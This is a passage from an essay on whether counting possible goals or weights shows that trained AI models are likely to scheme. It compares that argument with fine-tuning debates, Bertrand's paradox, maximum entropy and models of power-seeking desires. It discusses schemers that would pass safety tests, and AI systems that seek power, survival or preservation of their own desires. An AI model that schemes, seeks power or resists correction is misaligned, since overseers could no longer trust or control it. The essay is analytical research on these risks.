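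The second theorem rests on stronger assumptions. One is that the safe set is thinner than measure zero requires, with a dimension more than one below that of the whole space. In a room, a sheet of paper and a thread both have roughly zero volume, but a wandering fly is much more likely to hit the sheet. Another assumption is that training paths avoid sets as thin as the thread. This is reasonable for a fly that ignores the thread, but gradient descent moves toward lower values of the function it minimizes, and these can lead it to a thin set. If it minimizes (x − 3)² + (y − 4)² with steps of half the gradient, it reaches the point (3, 4) from every starting point in the plane, even though a point has dimension zero.

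So the practical conclusion, that finding a safe network would take a computer larger than the known universe, doesn't follow. The calculation behind it is about covering the space of weights with samples. It would equally imply that no one could find a network that translates French, since random weights would practically never do so. (Yao has a separate argument that checking a network's safety can be computationally intractable, which this criticism doesn't touch.)

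Some evidence also suggests that safe behavior occupies a region with positive volume. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) uses the concept of a safety basin, the connected region around an aligned model's weights in which the model still resists attempts to make it misbehave. Researchers measure the basin by moving the weights in random directions, and find that the model stays safe up to a certain distance and then abruptly becomes unsafe. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that safe behavior has measure zero, but the test measures only resistance to attacks, which a scheming model might also show.

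A sounder argument from small volumes needs an explicit premise about training. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) provides one in an argument for the opposite conclusion, that danger is rare. In high dimensions, the paper argues, the dangerous networks are an exponentially small share of those with a similar training loss. It then requires that training not increase this share by more than a constant factor C:

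P_end(dangerous) ≤ C × P_start(dangerous).

The paper gives reasons to expect this from training that rewards only accurate prediction and ignores the predictions' effects on the world. It still lists this as a separate requirement, because rarity alone doesn't guarantee it.

The strict counting argument needs a similar premise about non-schemers, that training does not increase their share of the goals that lead to high reward by more than a factor of C. In the earlier invented example, non-schemers had 3 of 1,000 such goals. The probability of a schemer would then be at least 97 percent if C were 10, but could be as low as 40 percent if C were 200.

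## The same problem in cosmological fine-tuning arguments

Philosophers debated tiny shares of an infinite range in cosmology well before anyone applied the idea to AI. Physical theories contain constants, such as the strength of electromagnetism, that physicists can measure but can't derive. Life seems to require some of these constants to lie in narrow ranges. For example, if the strength of electromagnetism had differed by more than a few percent, elements as complex as carbon would not be stable. According to the fine-tuning argument, the constants would be very unlikely to fall in such narrow ranges by chance, so something else must explain their values. The usual candidates are a designer, a vast number of universes with different constants, or a deeper physical theory.

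### Fine-tuning and coarse-tuning

McGrew, McGrew and Vestrup (2001), in *Probabilities and the Fine-Tuning Argument*, objected that a narrow range is not necessarily improbable. Pruss (2003), in *Fine and Coarse Tuning, Renormalizability and Probabilistic Reasoning*, explains their objection using a single constant K. Suppose K is 12.4, life requires K to be between 8.0 and 20.2, and the laws of physics make sense for any positive K. The objection is then as follows.

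1. To call the life-permitting range improbable, we need a probability distribution over the possible values of K.
2. We have no reason to favor any value, so intervals of equal length should get equal probability.
3. If K could not exceed a million, there would be such a distribution, and the life-permitting range would have a probability of about 0.001 percent.
4. But K can be any positive number, and no probability distribution is uniform over an endless range.
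5. So the narrowness of the life-permitting range doesn't give it a low probability, or any probability at all.

This is the normalizability objection. An obvious repair is to put an upper limit L on K, calculate the share of the life-permitting range, and then let L grow without bound. That share is 12.2/L, which shrinks to zero as the fine-tuning argument seems to need, but so does the share of every other finite range. Suppose life required only that K lie between one ten-billionth and ten billion. That would not seem remarkable, yet an argument from such "coarse-tuning" would be as strong as the original.

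Colyvan, Garfield and Priest (2005), in *Problems with the Argument from Fine Tuning*, make much the same objection. They add that if the probability of the constants were zero, the argument could not use Bayes' theorem to calculate the probability of a designer given those constants, because that would require dividing by zero.

Colyvan and colleagues also ask which values of K should count as possible. If every logically possible value counts, the range is infinite. If only values consistent with physics as we find it count, the actual value is the only one left, and its probability is 1. The argument needs a range between these two, large enough to make the life-permitting range look small but not so large that its share falls to zero. They remark that the choice of such a range would itself need fine-tuning.

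They do allow that the laws of physics might supply a distribution over a constant's possible values. But if we were unsure of its shape, the fact that the constants permit life would support a distribution concentrated on life-permitting values at least as strongly as it would support a designer.

### Restricting the range

Collins (2009), in *The Teleological Argument*, compares the life-permitting range only with values for which physicists can work out whether life would be possible. In a passage quoted by Craig (2023) in *A Fatal Objection to the Fine-Tuning Argument?*, Collins likens this to a medical trial that tests a vitamin on doctors and nurses because researchers can keep track of them for years. The trial is legitimate if there is no reason to think that doctors and nurses respond differently from other people.

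The philosopher John Leslie defended a similar restriction with the example of a bullet that hits a lone fly on a large blank stretch of wall. The hit suggests a marksman, even if flies cover the rest of the wall. Colyvan and colleagues reply that someone still has to say, without begging the question, how large the relevant stretch of wall is.

The blog post *Robin Collins' restricted principle of indifference* (2011) considers what happens if physicists learn to assess more values of K while the life-permitting range stays the same. If they can assess values up to 1,000, that range has a probability of 1.22 percent. If they can assess values up to a million, its probability is a thousand times lower. Collins could reply that physicists would have learned something relevant, that the larger values rule out life. But those values were possible all along, and the first calculation gave them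 no weight. If that made 1.22 percent too high, every later figure may be too high for the same reason.

The values that physicists can assess are also not a random sample, since they describe universes much like ours. The astrophysicist Luke Barnes argues that this bias should make life look more common than it is, much as people looking for bears will find more if they start near a recent sighting. This is a good reply to the worry about sampling, but we still need a measure to say what share of the sample permits life.

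### Priors that physicists already use

Barnes, in *A Reasonable Little Question*, takes the measure from the ordinary practice of testing theories. A theory with an unknown constant gives different predictions for different values of the constant. To find how probable the theory makes some data, physicists average over those values:

p(D | L) = ∫ p(D | α, L) p(α | L) dα.

Here D is the data, L the laws and α the constants. The term p(α | L) is a prior, a probability distribution over the constants before taking the data into account. Barnes argues that if the normalizability objection ruled out such priors, it would also rule out testing physical theories in this way.

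For constants with physical units, such as masses, Barnes takes the limits from the theories themselves. By a rough calculation, a single particle as heavy as the Planck mass, about a fiftieth of a milligram, would be its own black hole, and current theories can't describe this. He therefore spreads probability evenly up to limits set by this scale. The probability of a life-permitting value is then at most 10^-90 for the cosmological constant, which affects the expansion of the universe, and at most 10^-33 for the strength of the Higgs field, which gives many particles their mass. Treating the two as independent gives a combined probability of at most 10^-123. Barnes gets 10^-136 by including three numbers that set the masses of the electron and two quarks, on the assumption that pure numbers in physics tend to be around 1. He describes the usual justifications for that assumption as hand-waving.

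This largely answers the complaint that any finite range is arbitrary, because the limits come from physics and were not chosen to suit the argument. But they mark where current theories stop working, and larger values may still be possible. Barnes accepts this and asks only what to expect if our laws hold and the constants vary, as the best available approximation to a question about all possible universes.

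The result still depends on the shape of the prior. Barnes's figure for the Higgs field assumes a uniform distribution over the square of its strength. A uniform distribution over the strength itself would give about 2 × 10^-17, which is 16 orders of magnitude larger. If we ruled out squared strengths below 10^-40 of the Planck value and spread probability evenly over the logarithm, the probability would be about 3 percent. Barnes rejects logarithmic priors because zero is a permitted value, so they have no natural lower cutoff. He also notes that quantum corrections make the Planck scale the natural one for this quantity. These reasons for preferring one distribution to another come from physics, and the principle of indifference could not supply them.

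The comparison with ordinary physics is also less helpful because the data usually outweigh the prior when physicists measure a constant precisely, so the prior's exact shape hardly matters. The shape matters more when they compare whole theories. The fine-tuning calculation depends directly on the shape, because its answer is the share of the prior that falls within the life-permitting range.

### Accepting coarse-tuning

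Pruss thinks that coarse-tuning arguments are as good as fine-tuning arguments and that both are good. Suppose we learn that a bomb will go off somewhere in an infinite universe, with no place favored over any other. It would be irrational to worry about an explosion near Earth, and if the bomb did go off in a large city, we should suspect that someone had aimed it. Standard probability theory has no uniform distribution to represent this reasoning, so Pruss, like de Finetti, gives up countable additivity.

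Every finite range of K then has probability zero, but a set of values that extends to infinity can have any probability. For example, if life were possible whenever the part of K after the decimal point was below 0.1, the probability of life would be 10 percent. So whether this reasoning supports a designer depends on which values of K permit life.

Collins also accepts coarse-tuning if the range is infinite. According to Craig, Collins points out that the fine-tuning argument gets stronger as the range of possible values grows, and finds it odd that the argument should lose all its force when the range becomes infinite. But the infinite case differs in a relevant way, because only an infinite range requires us to give up countable additivity.

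Pruss tests his view with a bet. You stake ten thousand dollars and lose it if K is below 10^100,000. Otherwise you get your stake back plus one dollar. On his view it is rational to play, although he admits that few people would and suggests that they may be averse to risk. He adds that if their reluctance is justified, K has a positive probability of being below 10^100,000, and the problem of infinity disappears. That is correct, but the probability of life then depends on the shape of the distribution, which is no longer uniform.

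Pruss also raises a problem he can't solve, which is that the probabilities depend on how we write the laws of physics. We could replace the constant K with C = e^(−K), which always lies between 0 and 1. If C is uniformly distributed, the original life-permitting range has a probability of about 0.03 percent. The range of K from one ten-billionth to ten billion, which had probability zero before, has a probability of 99.99999999 percent. Pruss suggests that some intuition about which laws are simpler might help, but he does not find this satisfying.

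Fumagalli (2025), in *The Universe's Fine-Tuning Does Call for Explanation*, uses limits like Barnes's and infinitesimal probabilities to defend the fine-tuning argument. He also argues that it doesn't need a uniform distribution, only the claim that fine-tuning is much less probable by chance than on some other explanation. In his view, normalization problems affect so much of cosmology and statistical mechanics that they are no reason to single out this argument for rejection. Infinitesimals make a narrow range less probable than a wide one, but they leave both with a negligible probability, so the coarse-tuning problem remains. The comparison with chance also still requires a reason to think fine-tuning is improbable by chance, which is what the critics were asking for.

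### From constants to goals

Arguments about AI goals have a counterpart for each part of the fine-tuning argument.

| Fine-tuning argument | Argument about goals |
|---|---|
| Possible values of the constants | Possible goals |
| Life-permitting range | Acceptable goals |
| No known law fixes the constants | Nobody knows which goals training favors |
| Values that physicists can assess | Goals that a network can represent |
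| Prior taken from physical theory | Distribution taken from a theory of training |

The coarse-tuning objection is especially awkward for an argument from time horizons. If a goal's time horizon T is uniformly distributed, the probability of a beyond-episode goal approaches 100 percent as the upper limit on T grows without bound. This is true whether the episode lasts 100 hours or a million years. Anyone who relies on this calculation should therefore be just as confident that a model trained on million-year episodes would care about what happens after them.

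People also use the fine-tuning argument to explain constants that are already known, whereas they use the counting argument to predict the unknown goals of a future AI. If developers could establish that their models reliably ended up with acceptable goals, they would conclude that training favors such goals, not that they had been extraordinarily lucky. Colyvan and colleagues would likewise take life-permitting constants as evidence about the distribution.

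Developers could in principle collect this kind of evidence, because they design the training process and can repeat it with different random starting points and examine the failures. Cosmologists have only one set of constants to observe, and they could not have existed to observe a set that ruled out life. The main obstacle for developers is that a model's goals are much harder to measure than physical constants.

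### A comparison with creationism

SE Gyges's 2026 essay *Counting Arguments and AI* compares arguments about AI with another argument for a designer, in which creationists count the possible sequences of a protein, note that hardly any of them work, and conclude that evolution could not have found one that does. Some put the odds at one in 10^77 or one in 10^150. Gyges replies that mutation is random but evolution isn't, because selection preserves small improvements, and that working proteins tend to resemble other working proteins. For example, the proteins people use to see red and green are about 96 percent alike, so getting one from the other is much easier than building either from scratch.

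Gyges finds the same mistake in Yudkowsky's arguments that superintelligent AI would almost certainly kill everyone. These arguments emphasize how vast the space of possible minds is, but developers don't draw minds from this space at random. They start from existing systems, train on data produced by humans, and can test the results. However, some of Gyges's evidence that Yudkowsky relies on random draws is weak. Gyges treats the phrase "vanishingly unlikely", from a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, as a sign of such reasoning, but someone could also think an outcome very unlikely because of how training works.

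The biological mistake, unlike the cosmological one, is to assume that evolution samples uniformly from all possible protein sequences. A protein of 150 amino acids, each of 20 kinds, has about 10^195 possible sequences. That number is finite, so a uniform distribution over them exists, and the creationist's count may be accurate. For the physical constants, a uniform distribution may not exist, and nobody knows of a process that selects their values. In the strict counting argument for scheming, the normalizability objection applies to the claim that there are "more" schemers' goals, while Gyges's objection applies to the inference from "more" to "more probable".

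Gyges doesn't discuss scheming, and part of the objection has less force when applied to it. The strict argument counts only high-reward goals, and selection for reward can't favor one of two goals that earn the same reward, just as natural selection can't favor one of two proteins that work equally well. The point about resemblance still applies, though. Which of two equally rewarded goals emerges may depend on what the network has already learned, much as which of two equally good proteins evolves depends on what the organism already has.

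### Which replies carry over

Collins's restriction works better for goals than for constants in one way, because a constant might have had a value that physicists can't assess, while a network can't end up with a goal it can't represent. A network also has finitely many weight settings, so counting them avoids the normalizability objection. But the problem of the growing range remains if we spread probability evenly over the goals themselves. Suppose one network can represent horizons of up to 10,000 hours and a larger one can represent horizons of up to a million. With a uniform distribution over the horizon T, the probability of a goal confined to a 100-hour episode falls from about 1 percent to 0.01 percent, even if training favors the same goals in both networks.

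Pruss's proposal is unnecessary for a finite network. For an idealized, infinite space of goals, it would require us to accept the conclusion about million-year episodes. His bomb example also depends on there being no bias toward any location, and nobody thinks training is unbiased in this sense.

Barnes's approach is the most promising one to apply to AI goals, because it takes the distribution from the best theory of the subject instead of from ignorance. AI researchers have one advantage over Barnes, whose theories set limits on the constants but describe no process that produces them. Engineers choose the distribution of a network's starting weights and write the procedure that changes them. But Barnes can calculate which constants would allow stars and atoms to form, while nobody can yet calculate which weights would give a large network which goals.

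## Symmetry, maximum entropy and randomly sampled desires

Nobody has a theory of how training produces goals, so it would help if ignorance alone were enough to determine one distribution over goals. The best-known argument that it can be is in Jaynes's *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973). He thought the principle of indifference was unreliable when we apply it to events, because we have to guess which events are equally possible, but sound when we apply it to whole problems. Two people with the same information should assign the same probabilities, so if a problem has an answer, that answer can't depend on anything the problem statement leaves out.

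When we ask for the probability of a poker hand, for example, we don't specify the order of the cards before the shuffle. The answer must therefore be the same for every possible order, which gives every hand the same probability.

### Jaynes's answer to Bertrand

Bertrand asked how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle, and found the answers 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. Jaynes pictured the chord as a long straw tossed onto a circle on the floor. Bertrand didn't specify which way the observer is facing, how big the circle is or exactly where it lies, so the answer should stay the same if we rotate, rescale or shift the circle.

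Rotation only tells us not to favor any direction, which has no effect on the lengths of the chords. Rescaling does more. Let F(x) be the probability that a chord passes within a fraction x of the radius from the centre, and draw a smaller circle with the same centre and a times the radius. A straw that crosses the large circle also crosses the small one with probability F(a). Of the straws that cross both, a share F(ax)/F(a) pass within a fraction x of the small circle's radius. If the size of the circle makes no difference, this share must equal F(x), so

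F(ax) = F(a) · F(x).

The continuous solutions are powers, F(x) = x^q, where q is positive. A chord is long if it passes within half a radius of the centre, so the probability of a long chord is (1/2)^q. This is 1/2 if q is 1 and 1/4 if q is 2. Picking two endpoints at random doesn't fit any value of q. If the straws crossed one circle this way, a third of their chords would be long, but in a concentric circle half as wide, 48 percent of the chords made by the same straws would be long.

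We can find q by shifting the circle. For straws that point in the same direction, moving the circle changes all their distances from the centre by the same amount. A distribution that stays the same after every such shift must be uniform over distance. So q is 1, and the answer is 1/2.

Jaynes and a colleague, Charles Tyler, tested this by tossing broom straws from a standing position onto a circle five inches wide. The lengths of the 128 chords they obtained fitted the prediction very closely. Jaynes explained the fit by arguing that any other distribution would look different on a slightly displaced circle, and that someone who can't be sure of hitting a circle surely can't produce different patterns on neighbouring ones.

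### The same symmetries with darts and sticks

The experiment is impressive, but it tests a prediction about straws, which Bertrand never mentioned. *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups* (Drory, 2015) shows that the same three symmetries lead to Bertrand's other answers if we imagine a different procedure.

Suppose we throw darts instead of straws, and draw the chord whose midpoint is the dart. If we shift the circle, the dart is still the midpoint but the chord changes, whereas a straw stays on the same line and the midpoint of its chord changes. If the circle's position makes no difference, darts must be equally dense everywhere, and the answer is 1/4.

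Now suppose we spin a needle at the centre to choose a point on the circle, then spin it again at that point to choose the chord's direction. The circle's size and position don't affect either angle. But Bertrand didn't specify which way the experimenter faces for either spin, so the distribution must be uniform over both angles, which gives a probability of 1/3.

Drory used another experiment to answer the objection that straws are more natural than darts because a straw makes a chord directly, while a dart only marks a point. A pointed stick, balanced upright on the edge of a circle and released 700 times, fell across the circle 363 times. It made a long chord in 123 of those falls, or 34 percent, which is close to 1/3. If the probability were 1/2, we would expect about 182 long chords.

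Drory concludes that symmetry is a good way to work out the distribution once we have specified the procedure, but that it can't determine which procedure to use. The same ambiguity arises for AI goals. Suppose we don't know when a training episode will start. If an AI's goal concerns everything up to some calendar date, this ignorance suggests a uniform distribution over dates. If the goal concerns everything within some number of hours of the start, moving the start doesn't change the number of hours, so the symmetry doesn't constrain their distribution. We need to know which kind of goal training produces before we can use the symmetry.

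### Invariant measures

Jaynes's method is an instance of a general construction that uses groups of transformations. A group contains the combination of any two of its transformations and the reverse of each one. For a very broad class of groups, there is a measure on the group that none of its transformations change. This is called the Haar measure, and it is unique apart from a constant factor. In simple cases it also gives an invariant measure on the things being transformed.

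| Transformations | Invariant measure | Total size |
|---|---|---|
| Permuting n items | Number of items | n |
| Rotating a circle | Angle | 360 degrees |
| Shifting a line | Length | Infinite |
| Rescaling the positive numbers | Length on a logarithmic scale | Infinite |

The Haar measure has a finite total only if the group is compact, which roughly means that its transformations can't take us arbitrarily far away. Rotating a point around a circle never takes it off the circle, but repeated doubling takes a time horizon past any limit. So if we know so little about a horizon T that doubling it would leave our state of knowledge unchanged, the invariant measure can't be normalized. Setting a shortest and a longest horizon solves that problem but breaks the symmetry, because doubling moves the limits.

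Statisticians often use unnormalizable measures of this kind anyway, because enough data usually turns them into proper probability distributions. But if goals with every horizon perform equally well in training, their performance can't turn the measure over T into a proper distribution.

Requiring a measure to respect too many symmetries can also rule out every measure. On a line, only length and its multiples are unchanged by every shift, but rescaling changes them, so no measure respects both symmetries. Jaynes accepted that the wine and water problem may be similar, leaving so much unspecified that no distribution can respect all the symmetries.

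The statistician Harold Jeffreys found a rule that gives the same distribution under every parameterization. It makes the density proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the probabilities of the data change as the parameter changes. When we relabel the parameter, this square root changes by exactly the factor that the change-of-variables formula requires. But the Jeffreys prior depends on what data we expect to collect. If a coin lands heads with probability p, the density is proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)) for a fixed number of tosses and to 1/(p√(1 − p)) if we toss until the first head, and the second density can't be normalized. For goals, we would have to choose which behavior counts as data. Behavior in training can't help us compare goals that lead to identical behavior there, because its Fisher information about the difference between them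 is zero.

### Maximum entropy

Jaynes also championed the principle of maximum entropy, which can account for partial knowledge. Of the distributions consistent with what we know, we choose the one with the highest entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability. If we know only that there are n possibilities, this is the uniform distribution. If we also know that a die's average roll is 4.5 instead of 3.5, the probability of a six rises to 35 percent and the probability of a one falls to 5 percent.

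On a finite list of goals, maximum entropy has the same partition problem as the principle of indifference. With no other information, it assigns a probability of 25 percent to a schemer if we list Carlsmith's four kinds of model, and 99.7 percent if we list the 1,000 individual goals from the earlier example.

For a continuous quantity, the obvious formula, −∫ p(x) log p(x) dx, gives different results under different labels. The usual repair is to measure entropy relative to a reference measure m:

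−∫ p(x) log (p(x)/m(x)) dx.

This no longer depends on the label, as long as we convert m along with p. But if we know nothing else and m is normalizable, the distribution with the highest entropy is m itself, rescaled to a total of 1. We therefore have to choose an m that represents ignorance before we can use the formula. Jaynes proposed finding m by symmetry, which brings back the choice between straws and darts.

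Maximum entropy is more useful when we have some information. In the earlier example, the horizon T is between 1 and 10,000 hours and an episode lasts 100 hours. Suppose we learn that the expected value of T is 50 hours. The table gives the probability of a beyond-episode goal with and without this information.

| Reference measure is uniform over | Nothing else known | Expected horizon is 50 hours |
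|---|---|---|
| T | 99% | 13% |
| log T | 50% | 14% |
| 1/T | 1% | 1.7% |

Knowing that the expected horizon is 50 hours removes most of the disagreement, because no distribution with that mean, maximum entropy or otherwise, can give horizons over 100 hours a probability above 50 percent. But the expected horizon would have to come from evidence about training, and even when it is known, the highest figure in the last column is about eight times the lowest.

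### A measure over desires

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued for instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same means, such as staying alive and acquiring resources. This idea matters for the strict counting argument, which assumes that a very wide range of goals would give a model reason to seek power. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow (2024) investigates the idea by asking what an AI would do if its desires were randomly sampled from all possible desires.

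Gallow's model has a finite number of worlds, or ways everything might turn out. A desire function D gives each world W a number, D(W), that is higher the better W satisfies the AI's desires. The AI chooses the act with the highest expected utility, the average of D(W) weighted by how probable the act makes each world. Gallow calls desires randomly sampled if our probabilities for them meet three conditions.

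1. The expected value of D(W) is the same number, μ, for every world.
2. The distribution of each D(W) is symmetric about μ, so that a world is as likely to exceed μ by a given amount as to fall short by the same amount.
3. The values of different worlds are independent, so that learning how much the AI likes some worlds tells us nothing about how much it likes the others.

Many measures satisfy these conditions, including a bell curve, a flat distribution and anything else continuous and symmetric. This is an advantage, because a result that follows from the conditions holds for all of them.

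The most basic result is that for any two acts with different expected consequences, the AI is equally likely to prefer either one. This is because any desire function can be reflected about μ, so that a world valued at μ + 3 is instead valued at μ − 3. The reflected function is exactly as likely as the original, and it reverses the AI's preference between the two acts. So in a single choice between trying to gain power and not trying, each option has a probability of 50 percent, however many goals power would serve.

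With more than two acts, the probabilities can differ. Gallow assumes that the description of a world includes which act the AI chose, so no world can follow from two different acts. The expected utilities of the acts are then independent. An act A beats any one rival with probability 1/2. Learning that A has beaten some rivals suggests that its expected utility is high, so it beats the next rival with probability at least 1/2. The AI therefore chooses each of n acts with probability at least 1/2^(n−1), which is 25 percent for three acts and 12.5 percent for four. The probability is also at most 50 percent, because A must beat every rival to be the best act, and it beats any one of them with probability 1/2.

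### Why predictable acts do better

To say more, Gallow assumes that the values of all the worlds follow the same bell curve, with standard deviation σ. Let P_A(W) be the probability of world W if the AI chooses A. The expected utility of A is the sum of P_A(W) · D(W) over all worlds. Multiplying a random quantity by p multiplies its variance by p², and the variances of independent quantities add up. The variance of A's expected utility is therefore σ² times the sum of the squares of the probabilities, and its standard deviation is

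σ · √(Σ P_A(W)²).

The square root is the magnitude, or length, of the vector whose coordinates are the probabilities. It is 1 if A leads to a single world for certain, and 1/√k if A leads to one of k equally likely worlds. When an act could lead to many worlds, the ones the AI likes and the ones it dislikes tend to cancel out, so the expected utility stays close to μ.

A wider spread makes an act more likely to be the best of several, and also more likely to be the worst. In Gallow's example, the AI chooses among three acts, with probabilities of 38, 33 and 29 percent. We get these figures if, for instance, the first act leads to a single world, the second to either of two equally likely worlds, and the third to any of four.

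So randomly sampled desires favor acts that leave less to chance, but only modestly. Gallow doubts that this makes an AI more likely to seek power, because improving its own abilities or staying alive may make the future harder for it to predict.

### First steps and whole plans

Seeking power usually involves a series of choices. In another of Gallow's examples, each day an AI can either take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for a different prize the next day. If there are ten prizes and their values have the same distribution, the first has a 10 percent chance of being the best, so there is a 90 percent chance that the AI waits on the first day. More generally, the AI tends to favor steps that leave it more choices later. Gallow also finds that an AI has some tendency to preserve its desires. If it can either keep its desires and choose between a and b, or change them so that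 it will choose a, keeping them is better with a probability of 2/3, because two of the three possible results involve keeping them.

A commenter on Gallow's earlier draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, proposed an example in which an AI can improve its technology early and use it later, and expected most random desires to favor doing so. Gallow replied that seeking power early may leave more plans to choose from, but that these plans also leave more to chance, and he did not know which effect would be stronger in that example. The commenter then distinguished first steps from whole plans. Any two complete plans may be equally likely to be preferred, yet nearly all the best plans might begin by improving technology.

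A preference for more choices is also different from a preference for survival. Gallow considers an AI that can either stop safely or play Russian roulette, and that can choose again only if it plays a round and survives. He shows that randomly sampled desires make the AI more likely to play.

The 90 percent figure in the prize example depends on how we count prizes. Suppose the nine later prizes are nearly identical pens. An AI that likes one of them will like them all about equally, so the probability that it waits should be about 50 percent. The independence condition instead treats the nine pens as nine separate chances of finding something the AI loves. The probability therefore depends on the number of entries on a list, as it did when we split goals into variants.

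### Testing the conditions

Several commenters on the draft objected to the independence assumption, because desires normally treat similar worlds alike. This objection doesn't affect the result about pairs of acts. The argument from reflection works even if the desirabilities of different worlds are correlated, as long as the reflected desires are as likely as the original ones. The other results depend on independence.

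Suppose an AI can turn some steel into paperclips, staples, or half of each. The values of the first two worlds are independent, and the value of the mixed world is the average of those values plus a small random amount. If the first two values and the random amount are normally distributed, and the random amount has a tenth of the standard deviation of each value, the AI chooses the mixture with a probability of about 4 percent. If the mixed world's value were independent of the other two, the probability would be at least 25 percent.

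Correlation also weakens the preference for predictable acts. Suppose one act leads to a single world and two others each lead to one of 100 equally likely worlds. If the values of all the worlds are independent, the predictable act has a 48 percent chance of being preferred. If the values of worlds that could follow from the same act have a correlation of 0.9, that chance falls to 34 percent, barely above the one-third share it would have if all three acts were equally likely to be preferred.

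The symmetry condition is more restrictive than it seems, because it rules out an AI that is indifferent to most worlds and intensely desires a few. Suppose each world independently has a 10 percent chance of being worth 1 to the AI and is otherwise worth nothing. One act leads to a single world for certain, and another leads to either of two other worlds with equal probability. The AI has a 17 percent chance of preferring the uncertain act and a 10 percent chance of preferring the certain one, and is otherwise indifferent. The two acts are no longer equally likely to be preferred, although the other two conditions still hold.

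Training undermines the condition that all worlds have the same expected value. Suppose desires start out randomly sampled, with the same distribution for every world, and training's only effect is to discard those that don't favor X over Y. The probability that the AI also prefers X to a third world, Z, then rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Gallow calls it a fair concern that an AI trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task, but sets it aside to test Bostrom's argument on its own terms. The concern can't be set aside for the strict counting argument, which is about the goals that remain after selection for high reward.

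### Gallow's challenge to critics

A commenter doubted that these models correspond to reality. Gallow replied that the assumptions about rational choice were standard, so any disagreement had to be about the distribution over desires. Gallow had tried to be charitable by choosing the most natural distribution, and asked anyone who objected to name one that makes sense of the claim that an AI's desires will probably favor seeking power.

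This is a fair demand to make of someone who bases that claim on what "most" desires favor. It is less effective against a critic who thinks ignorance doesn't justify any distribution. One commenter took roughly this view, holding that every distribution is arbitrary except the one that training actually produces.

Another commenter suggested a Gaussian process, which is a Gaussian measure on functions, with a covariance that makes similar worlds have similar values. This would be more realistic, but someone has to decide how similar any two worlds are.

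*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) responds to Gallow with weaker assumptions. The utilities of different outcomes need not be independent, but swapping them between outcomes must not change the probability. Every region of possible utilities with positive volume must have positive probability, and complete indifference must have probability zero. Tarsney then proves that if one option leaves open every lottery over outcomes that a second option does, plus others, the AI is more likely to choose the first than the second. If the first option extends the range of lotteries in every direction, the AI chooses it with probability 1. Survival comes close to meeting the condition of including the alternative's lotteries, since an AI that survives can do nothing, which leads to roughly what would have happened without it. Tarsney accepts that real options rarely include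 one another in this way, because most choices involve tradeoffs.

Gallow's model has no such options, because each of its worlds includes the act the AI chose. A world where the AI survives and does nothing is different from one where it is destroyed, and an AI might prefer either. So the two models differ partly in how finely they describe outcomes.

Tarsney's symmetry also prevents us from treating some outcomes as more similar than others. If we can swap any two outcomes without changing the probabilities, the values the AI assigns to them must be equally correlated for every pair, so paperclips are no closer to staples than to human happiness. In Gallow's model with bell curves, giving every pair of worlds the same positive correlation would add the same random amount to every value, which doesn't affect the AI's choices. To make paperclips closer to staples than to happiness, we have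 to break the symmetry between outcomes, and we can't work out how to do that from ignorance alone.

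## Weighting goals by explanatory priority or simplicity

There may be good reasons to prefer some descriptions of goals over others, even though ignorance doesn't determine which to use. We could describe the possibilities in terms of whatever explains everything else, or give more weight to goals that are simpler to specify.

### Huemer's restriction

The philosopher Michael Huemer keeps the principle of indifference but limits where it applies. In *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic* (2009), he proposes that we assign equal probabilities only at the most explanatorily basic level, the level of the facts that explain the others. Causes are more basic than their effects, parts than wholes, and physical states than the mental states that depend on them.

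Suppose someone draws a marble that is red, blue or green, then makes sure that a lamp is on if the marble is red and off if it isn't. If we spread probability evenly over the lamp's two states, the lamp is on with probability 1/2. If we spread it evenly over the three colors, the probability is 1/3. Huemer's answer is 1/3, because the draw explains the state of the lamp.

Huemer treats continuous quantities the same way. In one example, Sue drives 100 miles at an average speed of between 50 and 100 miles per hour, so her trip takes between one and two hours. The probability that it takes less than an hour and a half is 1/2 if we spread probability evenly over times, and 2/3 if we spread it evenly over speeds. He chooses 2/3 because Sue's speed causes her trip to take as long as it does, even though we define speed in terms of time.

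In a later blog post, *Here, I solve the problem of induction for you*, Huemer applies the rule to the cube factory. The number of molecules in a cube determines its size, and this number is almost exactly proportional to the volume. He therefore spreads probability evenly over volumes, which gives 1/8. One reader replied that the manufacturer's intentions are more basic than the molecules. The manufacturer has to measure the edges to be sure of making cubes, so the reader preferred 1/2.

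Both answers follow Huemer's rule, and the choice between them depends on how the factory works, which the puzzle doesn't specify. If a worker sets a saw to a chosen length, the length explains the number of molecules. If the worker pours a chosen amount of molten iron into an adjustable mold, the amount explains the length.

We could also use the rule to choose between parameters for a goal's time horizon. If an AI used a stored discount factor to value future rewards, the discount factor would explain the horizon. We would then spread probability evenly over discount factors, which gave a beyond-episode goal a probability of about 1 percent in the earlier example. If the AI stored a deadline in hours, the deadline would explain the horizon, and an even spread over deadlines would give a probability of 99 percent. To apply the rule, we would have to know how the AI represents time.

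### Do goals explain behavior?

Belrose and Pope reject Huemer's rule but discuss it because they see it as the most plausible way to save the counting argument. Belrose later explained that this part of their post was for readers who still accept some form of indifference.

Someone who argues by counting possible goals needs a reason not to count possible behaviors instead. In Belrose and Pope's parody of the argument, counting behaviors leads to the false prediction that networks will only memorize their training data. In one example, engineers train a network to add two numbers of up to four digits, using 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Nearly all the functions that solve those 992 problems get most of the others wrong, but in practice networks learn to add.

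Huemer's rule supplies one if goals explain behavior, a view that Belrose and Pope call goal realism. They associate it with the idea that an AI has a "goal slot" separate from the machinery that pursues goals, so changing the slot's contents would redirect the machinery. They defend the opposite view, goal reductionism, which holds that a goal is only a summary of patterns in behavior. On this view, training gives the AI many habits that different situations trigger, and people may find it convenient to describe the result as pursuing a goal.

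They give several reasons to doubt that training will produce goal slots. Machinery that could serve any goal would have to store a lot of information that is useless for its current goal. Engineers also usually get better results by training a whole network for a task than by assembling separately trained parts. Both points bear on efficiency, but neither shows that trained systems lack separate parts. Hearts and lungs evolved together, yet they are distinct organs with distinct functions.

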